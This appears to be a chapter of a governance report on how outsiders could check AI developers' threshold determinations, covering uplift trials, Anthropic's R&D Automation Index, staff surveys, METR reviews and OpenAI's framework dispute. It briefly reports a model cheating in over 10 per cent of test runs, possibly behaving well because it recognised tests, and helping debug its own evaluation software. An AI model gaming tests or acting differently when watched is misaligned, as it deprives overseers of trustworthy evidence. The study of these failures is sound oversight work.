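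A low uplift result, like a low benchmark score, may also reflect poor elicitation. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40 per cent of those with access to a model never uploaded an image for analysis. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst a frontier model could do. An outsider who repeated the trial with equally inexperienced users could confirm the figure without learning what skilled users might achieve.

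### A developer's own biological trial

In 2025 Anthropic ran a much smaller trial of Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, summarised it from the model's system card. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The institute listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

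| | Hong and colleagues | Anthropic's trial, as the Future of Life Institute summarised it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 153 novices, with details of recruitment, background and drop-outs | Groups of 8–10, contracted through the companies SepalAI and Mercor |
| Task | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, with published success criteria | A written acquisition plan, in up to two days |
| Grading | Laboratory tests by staff who didn't know who had used a model | Deloitte, using a detailed rubric |
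| Advance registration | Public | None listed |
| Raw data | Counts for each group and analysis code, but no mention of individual records | None listed |

Anthropic has good reason to withhold some of this material. The participants' plans, or a rubric that sets out the key steps, might help a terrorist. But a list of scores marked only with each participant's group would reveal nothing about weapons, and it would let outsiders see whether most people improved or one or two exceptional plans produced the whole effect.

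This matters because the groups were so small. In a hypothetical trial with nine people in each group, the control group averages 30 points out of 100 and the group with the model averages 60, which looks like twofold uplift. If individual scores typically differ from their group's average by 20 points, the true gain could plausibly be from 10 to 50 points, which is 1.3-fold to 2.7-fold uplift on a control score of 30.

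Having Deloitte grade the plans is better than having Anthropic's own staff do it, because the staff might have hoped for a particular result. But independent graders can't correct for unusually weak recruits or a task that leaves out the hardest part of making a weapon. A good plan also doesn't show that the person who wrote it could carry it out in a laboratory.

The trial was one of several pieces of evidence behind Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. According to a summary of the company's *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the level of uplift at which its policy then required those safeguards. A rule that requires action when results are uncertain gives a developer less to gain from running a small, inconclusive trial.

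Anthropic has continued to run such trials. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a virology uplift trial, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a creative biology uplift trial.

### Felt and measured speed in programming

For AI research, uplift usually means speed, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. According to a later update (METR 2026), tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

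That result is now out of date, because the tools have improved a great deal. In August 2025 METR started a second trial, which eventually covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18 per cent less time, and the 47 new ones needed 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. And it was hard to time developers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

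Selection of this kind can hide most of the uplift. For example, a developer might have ten tasks. Seven take five hours each, and AI saves 5 per cent of that time. The other three take 20 hours each without AI and two hours with it, so the developer keeps them out of the trial rather than risk having to do them without AI. The trial then finds a 5 per cent saving, although AI would cut the total time for the ten tasks by 59 per cent.

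METR published the data from both trials, so outsiders can redo the calculations, but they can't recover tasks that developers never submitted. If an AI company ran the same trial on its own researchers, even more tasks would probably be missing, because those researchers use AI tools all day. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. These changes would reduce selection bias but make the experiments less like ordinary work.

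### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the underlying scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic counts Claude as leading the work at AL4, where AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

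By this measure, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic derived the figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work.

The result depends heavily on the boundary between AL3 and AL4. If 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above and 26 per cent was at AL4, then 64 per cent was at AL3. A slightly more generous rater who moved a tenth of the AL3 work up to AL4 would raise the Index from 26 to about 32 per cent. Claude may be a good rater, but outsiders can't tell from the published total.

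To confirm the Index, an outsider would need the records, the instructions Anthropic gave the rating model, and the rule for weighting large and small pieces of work. People could then rate a random sample without seeing Claude's answers, and another company's model could rate the rest. The outsider would also have to consider what the records leave out, such as decisions researchers make over lunch.

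*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic believes other developers could produce the same Index from their own data, with third parties validating it. This would help people compare companies. But an index calculated by OpenAI would not confirm Anthropic's 26 per cent figure, because that requires access to Anthropic's records.

Even if outsiders could confirm the Index, they could not tell from it how much faster the research was going. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the company would be only about 1.35 times as fast. In practice, AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, while new delays appear elsewhere. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

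### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled

Anthropic's trigger for AI research depends on a twofold acceleration of progress. Until autumn 2026, the company had concluded that no sustained acceleration of that size was happening. In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

One way to test this is to plot models' combined benchmark scores against time and compare the slopes before and after a chosen date. If a company's models gained 15 points a year before that date and 30 points a year afterwards, the rate of progress has doubled. This ratio can vary a lot with the date chosen. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic found ratios from 1.86 to 4.28, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the system card.

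Most of that range is above two, but Anthropic did not attribute the acceleration to AI. It said it could trace the gains to advances by human researchers, and that early claims of large contributions from AI had not held up when staff investigated them. It also argued that a roughly fourfold gain in staff productivity does not make progress four times as fast. Outsiders could calculate the slopes for released models, but could not check whether people or AI had made the advances without seeing research records and speaking to the researchers.

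Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

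METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9-fold on Anthropic's combined benchmark index, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported 1.7-fold, but METR also counted newer models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider with access only to public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. If that share applies to the increase above the old pace, AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7 times the old one:

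1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of the interval and 2.4 at the top. Whether progress has passed a twofold threshold may therefore depend on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part due to AI. It also depends on the comparison period, and METR noted that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads the report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had not accepted this when METR's report came out on 5 November. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised an analysis in the following weeks of where Anthropic stood against its policy.

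METR had enough access to challenge Anthropic's public risk report from August. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so the public can't check METR's reasoning. McCandlish accepted this drawback, arguing that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods, but a less convincing one for withholding figures that would reveal only how fast the company was moving. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was of that kind.

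Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates of their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, in informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

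### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern, which it describes as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". The claim doesn't trigger anything by itself, but a regulator that wanted a trigger for automated AI research might well consider using a similar claim.

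The post gives many figures about use. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This shows that researchers use the agents heavily, but the figure counts an agent's time even if the agent is slow or fails. Researchers also ran more experiments than before, though OpenAI notes that it also had much more compute.

The most relevant evidence is how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. However, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, and those tasks are shorter than the "few days" in OpenAI's definition.

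OpenAI left out cases in which the classifier was uncertain about the outcome, which could greatly affect the reported success rate. Suppose the classifier counts 480 successes, 120 failures and 400 uncertain cases. The reported success rate would be 80 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 48 to 88 per cent, even if every confident judgment is correct.

An outsider would first need OpenAI to state how many multi-day tasks the system must complete, how reliably, and with how much help. Experts could then check a random sample of past tasks, including the uncertain ones, against the agents' logs. Better still, an evaluator could choose new two- or three-day tasks and give them to both the system and skilled researchers. This would require OpenAI's cooperation and expensive researchers, but no scientific advances.

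### What outsiders could check if developers let them

For some questions, outsiders can't check a company's internal uplift results. Nobody can rerun Anthropic's 2026 without AI and compare the two years, so any estimate of AI's share of the acceleration will rest partly on judgment. Nobody can safely test whether a novice with a model would complete a real biological weapon. It may also be impossible to repeat an old trial exactly once the developer has withdrawn the model.

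Many other checks are possible, but developers have not allowed them or have not made them routine. Pre-registering a trial takes almost no effort. If the trial is hazardous, the developer could publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan and let an auditor check the plan against it later. A public list of all registered trials would make it harder to leave out one with unwelcome results, although a developer could still run a trial without registering it.

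Independent grading is nearly as easy. A second team with the right security clearance could regrade 20 written plans in a few days, without knowing who had used the model. If its scores were close to the first team's, outsiders could trust the grading more, though not the choice of participants or task.

Reviewers with access to logs and original answers can find plain mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. After taking account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make, METR no longer had a significant problem with how the company presented the evidence (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators inside the company,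 with access comparable to that of employees. These evaluators could regularly check productivity claims for such mistakes.

An outside team can also run the whole trial, as Hong and colleagues did with models that had no safety classifiers. But that trial lasted eight weeks, and evaluators rarely get a model more than a few weeks before release. A two-day planning exercise like Anthropic's would fit in that time, and an outside team could repeat it with more people for each major model. A full laboratory trial would usually finish too late to inform the release decision, though its result could still lead the developer to tighten safeguards or withdraw the model.

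## Expert judgment and the developer's final determination

People at the company weigh test scores and uplift results, then use their judgment to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. They increasingly have to rely on opinion because the strongest models now pass many of the tests that used to be decisive. Outsiders can usually read the determination and some of the reasons for it, but they see much less of how the company got from those reasons to the determination.

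### From test scores to a decision

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning that it could do the entire job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. The policy then in force required a model at that level to have a certain standard of security, which Opus 4.6 already had. The policy also required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had identified the risks from the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and had reduced them to an acceptable level.

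Anthropic began with automated tests. It had set a level for each one, and a score below that level was evidence that the model fell short of the threshold. On one suite of research tasks the level was 0.6, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. In another test the model had to speed up low-level code. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with an experimental harness, but only 190-fold with the standard one. It still failed a few tests. In one, it had to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language and passed 66 per cent of the complex test cases, short of the required 90.

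A model that passes these tests hasn't necessarily reached the threshold, because a researcher's job also includes weeks of loosely defined work. But Anthropic could no longer use most of the tests to rule the threshold out. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, and also observed that Opus 4.6 still failed many real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted to being in a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult".

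| Step | What Anthropic did | What the public can see | What the card leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Ran research tasks on several versions of the model | Scores, levels and short descriptions | Most of the tasks and the model's full attempts |
| Staff opinion | Surveyed 16 technical staff | The question in paraphrase, the totals and a summary of the follow-up | The questionnaire and individual answers |
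| Internal review | Had its Alignment Stress Testing team criticise the evaluators' report | That the review took place | The report and the criticism |
| Decision | Left it to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive | The result and the main reasons | Their discussion and any dissent |

Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could exploit this, but thought the risk was small because it had found no sign of such intentions. Readers of the card cannot tell which parts of the test software the model changed.

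Expert opinion also settled the biological determination. In one trial, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours to design novel biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had decided in advance that reaching the threshold would require both a significant difference between the groups and full success by at least some participants. The expert graders judged no plan highly creative or likely to succeed, so the result did not meet the threshold.

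In a second trial, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and Anthropic counted their critical failures out of a possible 18. It had previously treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered that threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles people would face in a real laboratory. The group with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, above both thresholds, so the change didn't affect this result. But if users of a later model averaged three failures, they would fall below the old threshold and not the new one. Outsiders know about the change because Anthropic disclosed it. Virologists would have to judge whether the reason for it was good, and most of them haven't seen the protocols.

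### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic asked the 16 respondents whether they thought it more than 50 per cent likely that Opus 4.6, with better harnesses and tools, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Several of those last five had given other answers that didn't fit, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It therefore gave the result as 0 of 16. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives a more accurate count. After the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, and one had never directly answered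 the question.

Contacting people to clear up a contradiction is reasonable, but Anthropic contacted only those whose answers implied a more capable model. If two of the other eleven had misread the question and given answers that implied a less capable model, nobody would have found out. The follow-up could therefore lower the number of positive answers but not raise it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change an answer, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

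METR considered the choice of answers a more serious fault. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would all have ticked it whether they each put the chance at 45 per cent, which would be alarming, or at 1 per cent, which would be reassuring.

The questionnaire's wording may also have influenced respondents. They read that it was one of the main inputs to the threshold decision, and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and either an option for a chance below 1 per cent or a free choice of percentage. It also doubted that staff could judge such things well, because developers in its own trial felt faster with AI but worked more slowly.

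The choice of respondents also affects the results. Anthropic's previous surveys concentrated on heavy users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This one deliberately included infrastructure and maintenance staff, but people who are not heavy users may not know the model well enough to say what it can do. Anthropic recognised both problems and hoped to survey a wider range of people in future.

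An earlier survey for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even smaller. Anthropic asked seven researchers whether that model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher, and none believed it could. Because the question and the type of respondent both changed, an outsider can't compare the two surveys to see whether staff opinion was moving towards the threshold. For Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic stated that the model was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. Customers can test Opus 5 only on their own work, so they can't check how well it does Anthropic's.

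### Acting as if a model had reached the level

A developer that is unsure about a model can wait for proof that it is dangerous, or apply the safeguards until it has proof that it isn't. If the evidence leaves a 30 per cent chance that the model is above a threshold, the developer would apply the safeguards only under the second approach.

OpenAI applied the safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026. This was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, though it acknowledged having no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal passwords. It also used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

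OpenAI took precautions with Astra for about three and a half weeks before it decided whether the model had reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that level for the unreleased model, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. It concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical.

Anthropic took a different approach with Opus 4.6, formally determining that the model was below AI R&D-4 but still writing the risk report that AI R&D-4 would have required. It had promised to do this for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that its compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". The staff survey therefore mattered much less in practice, because even if it was wrong, Anthropic had done most of what a correct answer would have required.

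This kind of precaution leaves outsiders with less to check. If a developer wrongly treats a harmless model as dangerous, the developer and its customers bear most of the consequences. Outsiders can therefore spend their limited time on the models that a developer has placed below a threshold.

The developer still decides how much doubt justifies caution. OpenAI had judged an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and expected its models to reach that level soon. It gave no probability for either judgment, so an outsider can't tell how much the evidence had to change before OpenAI became cautious.

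Precaution is also easier when it requires little extra work. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic mainly had to write a report, since the required security was already in place. The next threshold, AI R&D-5, would have called for much stronger safeguards that Anthropic had not yet specified in detail. A company willing to write a report as a precaution might not be willing to withhold a product for six months.

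### Whether OpenAI followed its own framework

An outsider might check whether the developer followed its stated process, whether the evidence supports the conclusion, or whether the conclusion is true. Passing one of these checks doesn't guarantee passing the others, since a company can follow every step and still misread the evidence, or reach a true conclusion from poor evidence. The process should be the easiest to check, because the rules are public and compliance usually produces documents.

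The release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to a public dispute about this. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model with High cyber capabilities from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks California law.

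OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said the system card had clarified its meaning. On OpenAI's reading, the extra safeguards are necessary only if a model combines High cyber capabilities with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

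Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

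OpenAI complied with its framework only if the framework requires the safeguards just for models with both High cyber capability and autonomy, and this model lacked autonomy. If High cyber capability is enough by itself, the safeguards were required regardless of the model's autonomy. A lawyer could form a view on the framework's wording from public documents, but the claim about autonomy depends on an internal judgment.

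OpenAI also handled two similar doubts differently. It couldn't establish whether the model reached High in cybersecurity, so it assumed the model did. It also had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, but there it concluded that the model lacked the capability. That conclusion may have been correct, since the indirect tests may have given clear evidence for it. But if OpenAI had taken a precautionary approach to both questions, the safeguards would have been required under either reading of the framework.

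The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny whether it was investigating. The argument resumed in July 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on rogue OpenAI models and some experts questioned whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use.

OpenAI's framework is not the only one that leaves room for such arguments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, taken mostly from risk management in other dangerous industries. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. The researchers found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often qualified important steps, including pauses in development.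 Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which means they had made no written commitment to have even their own auditors check the process. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and some may do more in practice.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports focus on whether the evidence supports each report's conclusion. The earliest, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR then reviewed two reports on Opus 4.6, one about sabotage by the model and one about the automation of research.

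METR had the full text of the sabotage report, a draft of the internal Alignment Stress Testing review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic argued that its training was unlikely to give a model dangerous goals, that its tests had found none in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but objects to parts of the argument.

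METR's main objection was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised the tests as artificial and behaved well for that reason. Anthropic's assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested that it might have missed more. On one of METR's own sets of long software tasks, for example, the model cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs. METR remained unsure whether the model could have hidden dangerous goals. It also found little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do alone, because the main evidence was again the survey of 16 staff.

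The public version of the report had five redacted passages. Anthropic said it redacted four to protect intellectual property and one to protect public safety. METR thought that disclosing them would have done Anthropic some harm without helping the public learn much more about the risk, although it believed the company could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

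METR withdrew or softened several objections after Anthropic gave it unpublished information. In one case, Anthropic revealed flaws in an experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks, and said the model was probably worse at this than the report claimed. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in the other experiments. Readers of METR's review know that these exchanges took place, but have to trust METR's judgment of most of Anthropic's answers.

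In its review of the research automation report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. One gap was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. METR argued that progress could still accelerate dangerously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

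METR agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests, and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. Evidence from public use accumulates only after release, so Anthropic could not have used it in making the determination.

Anthropic had some control over these reviews through a non-disclosure agreement with METR and the right to veto publication. It required no redactions in the research review, and METR rephrased one minor point in the sabotage review to reveal less about the model's training. The veto could in principle have kept an unfavourable review from the public, but Anthropic let METR say that a review was under way, so its absence would have been conspicuous. METR wants to limit such control to redactions in future.

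These reviews also depend on someone arranging them. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not. METR later worked inside the company and found that the report understated acceleration, which shows that a review was worth having. Outsiders without such access can still criticise a published determination, as MCNAIR did for the chemical and biological determination on Claude Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run larger human trials and conduct independent risk assessments.

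### Scoring forecasts and comparing panels

Whether a determination was true often becomes clear only later, if at all. But if experts state their judgments as probabilities about something that others can observe, outsiders can score them afterwards. A common method is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the expert gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one employee gives a 5 per cent chance that a model will complete eight of ten specified week-long research tasks by June, and another gives 40 per cent. If the model fails, they score 0.0025 and 0.16. If it succeeds, they score about 0.90 and 0.36. Answers to the question in Anthropic's survey couldn't be scored this way, because everyone who answered "unlikely" gave the same answer, whatever probability they had in mind.

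One forecast that others could check came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions about AI from experts and skilled forecasters. The median forecast for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems, was 14 per cent, but models reached 33 per cent. If company experts underestimate progress to a similar extent, their assurances that a model is still below a threshold deserve less confidence.

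That is only one question, though, and it concerns a programming test rather than a danger. Staff who use unreleased models every day may also forecast better than outsiders, but outsiders would need a long record of forecasts to check this. Suppose an expert gives each of 20 events a 10 per cent chance, when the true chance of each is 20 per cent. There is still about a one in five chance that two or fewer of the events will happen, which would make the expert look well calibrated or even too cautious.

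Outcomes will never provide a usable score for some of the most important judgments. For example, a developer may have to decide whether a model could help terrorists make a pathogen and therefore needs strong safeguards. The absence of an attack doesn't show whether the developer decided correctly, because safeguards may have prevented one and such attacks are rare anyway.

Outsiders can also compare the conclusions of independent panels, as they might with several auditors. High agreement can be misleading when most models are below the threshold. Suppose two panels each judge 20 models and place 18 of them below it. Even if they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree 82 per cent of the time. If they actually agree on 18 models, or 90 per cent, they have made up less than half the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

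(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Statisticians call this result Cohen's kappa. Between them, the panels placed three models above the threshold, but they agreed on only one of those three. A regulator told only that the panels agreed 90 per cent of the time would greatly overestimate how well they agreed on which models were above the threshold.

Even real agreement between the panels may come from a shared mistake. If they disagree, the developer learns that its conclusion depends on which panel it asked, but not which panel is right.

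Forecast scores usually arrive too late to help with the current determination. The three-month period in the Opus 4.6 survey ended in May 2026, but customers had been using the model since February. Good scores on past questions could help a developer choose whose judgment to trust next time, if the next question is similar enough. Panels could report before a release if they got the evidence early, but if one put the chance of danger at 10 per cent and another put it at 40, someone at the company would still have to decide.

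## Should checkability count when a trigger is chosen?

Outsiders can check a training compute figure far better than a company's judgment that its model is safe, but only the judgment is about the danger itself. Whoever chooses a trigger has to decide how much relevance to that danger, if any, to give up for an input that outsiders can check.

One argument for giving checkability some weight goes like this:

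1. A developer usually gains if a trigger doesn't fire.
2. If outsiders can't check the input, the trigger can fail to fire when it should, and nobody outside the company will notice.
3. If a trigger can fail unnoticed, other people have no ground for relying on it.
4. Other people are supposed to be able to rely on triggers, so checkability should count when someone chooses one.

Checkability is a reason to prefer one input, though there may be a better reason to choose another. California already makes external verifiability a factor in its yearly review of which developers SB 53 covers. Another factor, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, is whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. The Institute for Law & AI likewise wants a threshold to be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk.

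### Why a reading may come out low

Extra duties take time and money, so a developer usually prefers its model to stay below the threshold. But a high rating can impress customers, and lawsuits could ruin a developer that misjudged a dangerous model. The threat of lawsuits is limited, though, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth €50 billion causes a catastrophe that does €500 billion of damage, it pays at most a tenth of the cost.

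*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, claims that over the past two years the three leading developers have all retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them. ARI is campaigning for binding federal rules, and changing an inconvenient rule is different from misreporting a measurement. Still, the claim is consistent with the premise that companies find their triggers burdensome.

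Nobody has to lie for a reading to come out low. Suppose a trigger is set at 80 per cent on some test. A model would average 82 over many runs, and single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of five points. One run then has about a 34.5 per cent chance of coming out below 80. The team accepts any score below 80, but if the score is higher it suspects a fault, repeats the test once and reports the second result. The chance that it reports a score below 80 is now:

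0.345 + (0.655 × 0.345) ≈ 0.57

Every run was sound, and everyone on the team may have been sincere.

A developer can also avoid finding out whether its model has dangerous capabilities by not testing for them, which leaves no false result for an outsider to find. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if dangerous capabilities brought a developer under regulation, developers would have a perverse incentive not to investigate them.

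Checkability is also useful when the developer has no motive to prefer a low reading. An engineer might divide by the wrong number of participants by mistake, and an outsider with the data can find the error.

### What outsiders would notice

Outsiders sometimes discover that an input was wrong even though they had no regular way to check it. An employee may speak up, or the company may later give an outside evaluator access, as Anthropic did before METR concluded that Anthropic's risk report had understated acceleration. Such discoveries are irregular and often come after the decision that should have depended on the input.

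An input that outsiders could check is also not much use if no outsider checks it, or if the one who does would rather find nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues compare auditors whom AI companies choose and pay with the financial auditors who approved things without real scrutiny before the 2008 crisis. They warn that such auditors may favour the client, consciously or not, and want research into alternatives such as having insurers pay the auditors, because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk.

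A bigger problem for the argument is that a trigger with a perfectly checkable input can also fail unnoticed. If a model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, below California's threshold, could help someone make a weapon, an auditor might confirm the compute figure exactly, find that the threshold had been applied correctly, and still miss the danger. The premise about unnoticed failure therefore counts against irrelevant inputs as much as against uncheckable ones.

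People can also have reason to rely on what they can't check. Patients rely on surgeons whose judgment they can't assess, partly because surgeons have track records and hospitals notice when patients die. A developer builds up a track record of determinations much more slowly.

Suppose outsiders think a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and each of its models has a one in ten chance of being dangerous. A careful developer reports every model correctly, and a careless one calls every model safe. If the developer reports on ten models, a careful one has a 35 per cent chance of calling them all safe (0.9^10), while a careless one always will. After ten such reports, the chance that the developer is careful falls from 50 to 26 per cent. A single report of danger would have shown that it was careful.

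Real outsiders have other evidence, and accidents might eventually expose a careless company. But the example shows why OpenAI's decision to place Astra at Critical is better evidence of its honesty than a long series of low determinations would be. Outsiders who can't check a determination still have some reason to rely on it, but they have less, so checkability should count when a trigger is chosen.

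### The case for training compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is currently the most suitable metric for deciding which models regulators should look at. Developers can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training starts. Cloud providers can help verify it without seeing the model's design, although this works less well near a threshold. Training costs also rise with compute. They estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold spares most small companies.

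They accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect, and the imprecision accumulates. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

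Heim and Koessler argue that the duties a trigger imposes should depend on its input. A crude input should trigger duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. The test results should then determine whether the developer needs expensive safeguards, because they measure the danger more directly, although they are harder to verify.

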